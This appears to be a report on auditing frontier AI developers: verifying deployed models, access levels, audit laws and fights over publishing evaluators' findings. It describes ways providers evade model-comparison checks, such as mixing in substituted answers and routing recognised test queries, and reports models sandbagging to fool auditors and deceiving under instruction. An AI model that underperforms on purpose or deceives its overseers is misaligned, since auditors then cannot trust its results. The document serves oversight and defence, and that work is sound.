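Drift can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's servers that stopped the model from choosing its most likely next words. For weeks, some users who wrote in English received stray Thai or Chinese characters. Moonshot compared other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model with its own, and some matched only 61% to 72% on rough measures of tool use.

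### Hashes of the weights and configuration

The developer can define the audited system by hashing the weights, the serving code, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the routing rules, the list of tools and the sampling settings. Separate hashes are better than one for the whole bundle because they show the auditor which part has changed. A hash of the weights alone would not have revealed Anthropic's bug, because the weights did not change.

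A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show which file the servers have loaded. A developer can hash version A, let the auditor test version A and serve version B to customers. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a trusted auditor has this problem, since a company may submit something other than what it used in production, on purpose or by mistake.

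In earlier schemes, a regulator signs a hash of the approved model, and customers can verify cryptographically that their answers came from it. Arc, a later system, gives each customer a short receipt that ties together the training data, the model, the customer's input and the answer. If the customer later disputes a decision, the audit has to use the original data, model, input and answer. Arc is meant for cases such as banks jointly training a credit model without showing one another their customers' records.

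Many companies quantize their models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing. This also changes the hash completely, even though the model may answer almost exactly as before.

### Comparing the answers

An auditor without access to the servers can collect many answers from the product and compare them statistically with the audited model's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to both systems and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. Their test statistic is

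distance = average match within the audited model's answers + average match within the product's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups.

If the two systems are the same, answers match equally well within and between groups, and the distance is about zero. Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long, and two answers share on average 20 tokens within the first group, 22 within the second and 18 across the groups. The distance is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and counts how often the distance is 6 or more.

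With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples more than half the time. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

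Miao, Huang and colleagues developed a cheaper test for catching resellers that secretly substitute a less expensive model in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026). The test relies on models' odd preferences when asked to pick a letter, number or color. The auditor asks a trusted copy of the model five such questions, 1,000 times each, and stores the results, then asks the suspect service each question 50 times.

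Suppose the trusted copy picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the suspect service picks it in 18 of 50. Under a standard chi-squared test, identical models would differ by at least this much in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. The auditor combines the results for all five questions into one probability and rejects the claim that the models match if that probability is 5% or less.

Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 current models. For the four they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. That average covers 15 substitutes for every honest service, so the false-alarm rate could still be 5%. At that rate, an auditor who tested an honest service daily would expect about 18 false alarms a year, and should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

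The same model can fail the match. When Miao and colleagues kept the model and made only minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time, but the other models often failed after some of these changes. The test can also miss changes that matter, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every time under at least one change they classed as large. A pass is good evidence that the model was not swapped, but much weaker evidence that the system prompt is the same.

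### Evading the comparison

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to fool such checks. When one answer in five came from a quantized model, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest one. Detecting this mixture takes roughly 25 times as many answers as detecting a full substitution, because the mixture differs from the honest service by only a fifth as much. With the cheaper test, that means about 6,250 requests and at most $1.20.

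Evasion is harder to prevent when the provider can recognize the test. Its server can detect a suspicious pattern, such as the same question about colors arriving 50 times, and route those requests to the audited model. The auditor should therefore use several ordinary customer accounts, spread the requests over days and include questions that resemble normal work. For products that act as agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar statistical test to the agent's choice of tools.

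Other simple checks are even weaker. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test before quantization and 77.8% after. Asking a model for its name reveals at most the model family, and a system prompt can make the model give a false answer.

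An auditor checking the developer itself can't treat the developer's official service as the trusted copy, as Miao and colleagues do, because that service is under audit. The auditor therefore has to collect the reference answers during the audit, from the same system that produced the test scores and under the settings that customers will get. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use such statistical signatures from AAL-2 upward.

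### Replaying answers with the weights

An auditor who can run the weights can do a much more precise test by trying to reproduce the deployed model's answers. When a model chooses a token (a word or part of a word) at random, a starting number called the seed determines the random numbers it uses. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the auditor should get nearly the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where a token differs, they measure how much higher the auditor's copy scored its own choice than the deployed model's, because rounding errors on different chips should change the choice only when the scores are close.

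This method distinguished a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens, roughly one long paragraph. Smaller changes took more text to detect, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a slight increase in the randomness setting of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same increase was harder to detect in a larger model running on two types of chip, because results differed between the chips even when the model and settings were unchanged.

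The auditor could send questions through a customer account, ask the developer afterwards for the seeds and the full input, and replay the answers on its own premises. Because the replay includes the system prompt, it would also tend to expose a prompt the developer had misreported. It would not show how other customers' requests were handled, so the auditor should also replay a random sample of ordinary traffic, subject to privacy rules.

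### Hardware attestation

Some chips can report what they are running. They create an *enclave*, a sealed part of the computer with encrypted memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The check works as follows:

1. The auditor reviews the serving program and records the approved hashes of the program, weights and configuration.
2. The chip starts the enclave and hashes the program as it loads. The program then hashes the weights and configuration.
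3. The program creates a new encryption key and keeps the private half inside the enclave.
4. The chip signs all the hashes, the public half of the new key and a random number from the auditor. It signs with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract from the chip.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old report. The encryption key prevents the developer from showing a genuine report from one machine while sending customers to another. Customers encrypt their questions with the key in the report, so only the enclave that produced the report can read them.

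As Allen and colleagues explain, such a report can certify that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. It does not certify that the program is safe. If the program fetches a web page, the hardware can help confirm which site the page came from, but not that the page is accurate.

### Attestable audits

A benchmark can also run inside an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a developer that won't share its weights and an auditor that won't share its test questions. Each side checks the enclave's report, then encrypts its files and sends them to the enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score.

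The same model can later serve customers from another enclave, which will not start if the hash of the weights differs from that of the audited model. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the answer to the model and the model's score. If the developer wants to serve a quantized version, an enclave can quantize the weights and sign a statement that links the old hash to the new one.

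Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a quantized 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar CPUs without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the 48-fold gap with the GPU came from using CPUs.

Newer GPUs also have enclaves. Cai and colleagues measured an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100 chip and found that protection reduced its output by 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which would be closer to the load on a busy commercial service. The largest models run on many chips together, which neither experiment tested. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried mutually protected evaluations in H100 enclaves, but so far only on small systems that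 were not in commercial use.

In this design only the total score leaves the enclave, so the auditor can't read the traces to check whether the model cheated. The auditor could have the test code search the traces inside the enclave and release a few samples, but the developer would have to agree to that beforehand.

Zero-knowledge proofs of a score would remove the need to trust a chip, but they are far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a test with 500 one-token answers would take about 15 days. Like a proof of training, such a proof applies only to a committed set of weights, so the developer would still need to prove that customers' answers came from those weights.

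### What the auditor still has to trust

Hardware attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip maker. If the maker leaked its signing keys, or a government compelled it to misuse them, false reports could pass every check. Researchers have also broken enclaves by observing patterns in encrypted memory, sending malicious interrupts and tampering with memory modules. Memory tampering is a particular concern in audits because the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the machines.

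Auditors can reduce these risks but not remove them. They can reject reports from firmware with known flaws. Brundage and colleagues, who reserve hardware attestation for AAL-4, would also have auditors take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that a false result would require every maker's chip to fail. But this puts a copy of the weights and questions on each type of chip, so a single broken enclave can leak them.

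The report covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the filters run on a separate server, matching weights don't show that the filters are on. The developer may also have other machines that produce no reports. The auditor can look for these by comparing the number of tokens that attested machines processed with the number that customers paid for. Better still, customers can use software that connects only to machines with a valid report, though this protects only the customers who use it.

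### When a conclusion should lapse

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the model version, safety configuration and route to users that it covers, and to define the changes that would require a new review. Checking which conclusions depend on the part that changed is more workable than ending the certificate whenever a hash changes, since even correcting a typo in the system prompt would change a hash.

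| Change | Conclusion about what the model can do without safeguards | Conclusion about the safety of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Lapses | Lapses |
| Quantization | Stands if a short re-test agrees | Stands if a re-test of refusals agrees |
| New system prompt | Stands if the auditor had tried similar prompts | Needs a re-test |
| Looser filter | Stands | Lapses |
| New tool, such as internet access | Lapses unless the auditor tested with it | Lapses |
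| Some users routed to another model | Stands for the audited model | Lapses for those users |
| Newly discovered flaw in the chip | Stands unless the test relied on that chip | Unproven until the developer fixes the machines |

The auditor should set the pass mark for re-tests in advance. For example, a certificate could lapse if a filter's detection rate on 1,000 private test requests falls by more than two percentage points. If the rate was 95%, chance alone would rarely produce such a drop. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds for what counts as material.

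Checks should be more frequent where change is faster. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, holding a special review after each release or serious incident, and monitoring the product's behavior and configuration automatically and continuously. Even a weekly comparison of answers that caught every change would find it three or four days late on average. Attestation can stop a changed system before it answers any questions, but only if the enclave hashes the part that changed.

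## Who may see, keep and publish the evidence

Nearly every check described so far needs something only the developer can supply. An auditor needs the model's weights to replay its answers, and the company's accounts to compare a list of datasets with its purchases. Unless a law or contract sets the terms, the developer decides whether to hand these over, how long to keep them and how much of the auditor's report the public may read.

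### Access by degrees

An auditor with *black-box* access can send a model questions and read the answers. *White-box* access adds the model's internals. *Grey-box* access falls in between, for example when the auditor also sees the probability of each token. The auditor can also learn about the company as well as the model from logs, documents and interviews, which a developer can provide with or without access to the internals.

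| Access | What the auditor can do with it | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Test the product as customers get it | Rivals can train an imitation on the answers |
| Queries with the filters off | Look for abilities that the filters hide | Harmful answers may leak |
| Token probabilities | Run membership tests and compare two models precisely | Outsiders may work out details of the model's design |
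| Activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers) | Look for signs of lying, or of suspicion that a test is under way | The same, in more detail |
| Weights | Fine-tune the model and replay its answers | Someone may steal the whole model |
| Logs and training data | Recompute scores and search for undisclosed sources | Personal data and trade secrets may leak |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Find out whether the company follows its own rules | Rivals may learn its plans |

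*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Some later experiments support this. In the sandbagging study led by AISI, the models fooled auditors who worked from their answers, while fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a contest to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team limited to queries did not. But the paper also cites a comparison in which lie detectors that read a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that read its output.

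### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, that used information from the audited model to produce a verdict. They varied how far into the model the probe's access reached, how many queries it could learn from, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations produce equally good audits, an auditor can trade some of one resource for more of another.

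The table gives the results for three audit tasks. The last two use AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect sorting).

| Task | Models under audit | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10 if the probe is large enough | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 |
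| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the AUC from about 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 per model, but not if the probe sees only the answer | Rarely helps |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Adds 0.13 for the first layer the probe can see, and 0.01 or less for each further one | Adds 0.17 without any layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

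The first task resembles the bias audits of hiring software that New York City has enforced since July 2023. The gap between the groups is a property of the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough answers, and more queries can replace deeper access. Suppose a model's answer is yes for 62% of one group and 50% of the other. With 50 queries per group, an auditor's estimate of this 12-point gap will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 queries per group, the typical error falls to about 1 point.

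More queries could not replace deeper access to the model in the second task, where a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers picked a substitute input that reversed the answer but left the model about equally confident. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to the score behind the answer helped, and so did access to the layer closest to the input, which probably retains information about the input that later layers lose.

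The lie-detection test used transcripts in which a system prompt had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. With 3,000 transcripts but no layers of activations, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.92, so adding the layer helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. Mistral's model was the only one for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A developer that refuses to share its weights might still agree to share one layer's activations, which would give the auditor most of the benefit in a task like this.

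The same probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one kind, in which a model under pressure to avoid harm picks an answer it would not otherwise give. Training on more transcripts often made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had fit the details of one kind of lie too closely.

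These simulations leave out much of what makes a real audit hard. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five inputs. The researchers trained the probes on examples whose right verdict they knew, but a real auditor rarely has thousands of confirmed lies. The simulated developer used a single trick and did not adapt to the auditor. The trade-off charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which favours combinations whose results vary a lot. The experiments did not cover weights, training data, logs or documents, which Goyal and colleagues leave to later work.

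They recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. That makes sense when the auditor is measuring a known property of a model, but it does not help an auditor find out whether the developer ran a test and never reported it, because the auditor cannot learn that by querying the model.

### Laws, proposals and pledges

Three American states enacted measures on AI auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones. The table also includes a federal bill and a voluntary agreement.

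| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year. The law also has rules on access to the results, on keeping them and on publishing them |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | A state agency brings together working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | The state keeps a register of AI auditors, and nobody outside it may offer or conduct an AI audit |
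| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted, but orders only a study | A legislative commission recommends a law for licensing auditors, which legislators could take up in early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 | Frontier developers would face audit requirements |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, released on September 29, 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

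The Transparency Coalition describes only one of the state measures, the Illinois law, as an audit mandate. California's new laws regulate auditors. Its older law, SB 53, requires developers to publish summaries and report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the duty to report, because the law covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time.

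The six companies that signed the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported its signing in September, when it had no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3, as described by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to

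- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting by then of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

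The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but she is right about the gap, which could let two developers keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

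### How the developer's choices shape the evidence

An auditor can have deep access and still see an unrepresentative part of the evidence. Suppose a company made 400 decisions to change a model's safeguards, and 20 of them broke its own rules. An auditor who draws 60 of the 400 files at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the company first sets aside 200 files as unfinished or legally sensitive, and 18 of the 20 are among them, an auditor who draws 60 of the remaining files at random has only a 51% chance. This can happen without the company hiding anything on purpose, because decisions made in a hurry may be both more likely to break the rules and more likely to be badly documented.

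OpenAI and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed on seven questions in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. An agreed list protects both sides from an open-ended inquiry. But its writers do not yet know what the evidence contains, so the terms should let investigators add a question when they find something unexpected.

Delayed publication can make a correct conclusion less useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action in time, but the public learned of this disagreement nearly four months after the date the review covered.

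Redactions come last, after the auditor has seen the evidence. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

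METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers learn METR's interpretation but cannot judge whether another fits better. Although METR had some of the deepest access that any outside group has described, readers must still take its published conclusions largely on trust.

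### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private talks both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks.

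The companies' main fear is that evaluators working in their offices will take trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a security argument, that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and says that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic described its redactions of METR's November study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but anyone who worries about a race between developers could also see it as a safety reason.

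The case for free publication starts from the fact that company secrets are often also safety evidence. The amount of computing that went into a model, for example, interests competitors and also bears on how capable the model is. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The companies have a financial reason to call an unwelcome finding a secret, since they were seeking trillion-dollar valuations at the time of the talks. They also choose their evaluators, and evaluators who depend on a company for their next invitation may soften a report without being asked.

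Both companies dispute parts of this account. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it does not want to approve whole reports, but usually removes secret details and lets reviewers say when the cuts were large. The two sources told Reuters that both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by October 8.

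By METR's account, its terms with Anthropic have changed. Jurkovic and colleagues published their October 20 review under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. For the November reports, METR says Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing.

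The newer terms are better for readers, even though the November study lost more of its evidence, because redaction leaves the conclusion in place and shows where support is missing. The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to particular facts, such as a training method or an unpatched security flaw, and rarely to a conclusion like "we think the company's threshold may already have been crossed", the substance of which METR was able to publish.

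### Remedies and how far anyone has tried them

To guard against hand-picked files, the auditor should draw the sample and also build the list it is drawn from, using records such as server logs and payments. OpenAI's outside investigators did something similar when they traced random messages back to transcripts, which they could do because OpenAI had given them both.

Secure rooms address the fear of leaks. OpenAI had the investigators read its files on its premises. Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. But the company can probably see which files its visitors open, and the evidence stays behind when they leave. If company staff also sit in on interviews, as some of the proposals in the Reuters story might allow, employees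 are likely to speak less freely. A better arrangement would let the company control what leaves the room without letting it decide who talks to whom inside.

Evaluators can reduce the need for observers by guarding information well. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename. A ban on working for two companies at once would protect information further, but it would make evaluations that cover several companies harder to staff. METR covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise in early 2026. Under a ban, an exercise like this would need a separate team inside each company, and few people have the skills.

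The remedy with the longest record is a statement of what was withheld. For that exercise with four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed a conclusion. The November study has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Such statements show readers that evidence is missing, but not always whether it supported the conclusions. A second reader with the same access, such as a government institute, could confirm that each redaction fits the reason the company gave.

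Retention has had less attention than publication, and the law covers it only in part. SB 53's five-year rule applies to the full text of redacted documents, and Illinois has retention rules for audit results. But a result is hard to re-examine once the traces and logs behind it have been deleted. A sensible rule would make the developer keep them for as long as anyone relies on the conclusion, plus some years for disputes. The auditor could hold hashes of the files so that any later change could be detected. Long retention has risks, since the files may contain customers' conversations or instructions for an attack, but encrypting them and limiting who can read them is a better response than deleting them early.

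Developers still pay for much of the evaluation work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, although Bot Mutiny notes that the company supplied free tokens. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it. These arrangements remove some conflicts of interest, but the developer still picks the evaluator and can decline to invite it back. Governments pay for some testing through AISI and CAISI. Under a pooled fund, every developer would contribute and someone else would choose the auditors, but this remains a proposal.

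Oversight of the auditors has barely begun. The Transparency Coalition expects concern for their reputations to provide some discipline, as in accounting, where Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Enron's investors had lost their money by then, and an auditor's reputation suffers only if its mistakes are discovered, which heavy redaction makes less likely. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, and independent reviewers to check their work. California's register and standards could provide the basis for that. Whoever oversees the auditors will also need to read their files, including the passages the developer removed from the published report, so audit contracts should allow this from the start.
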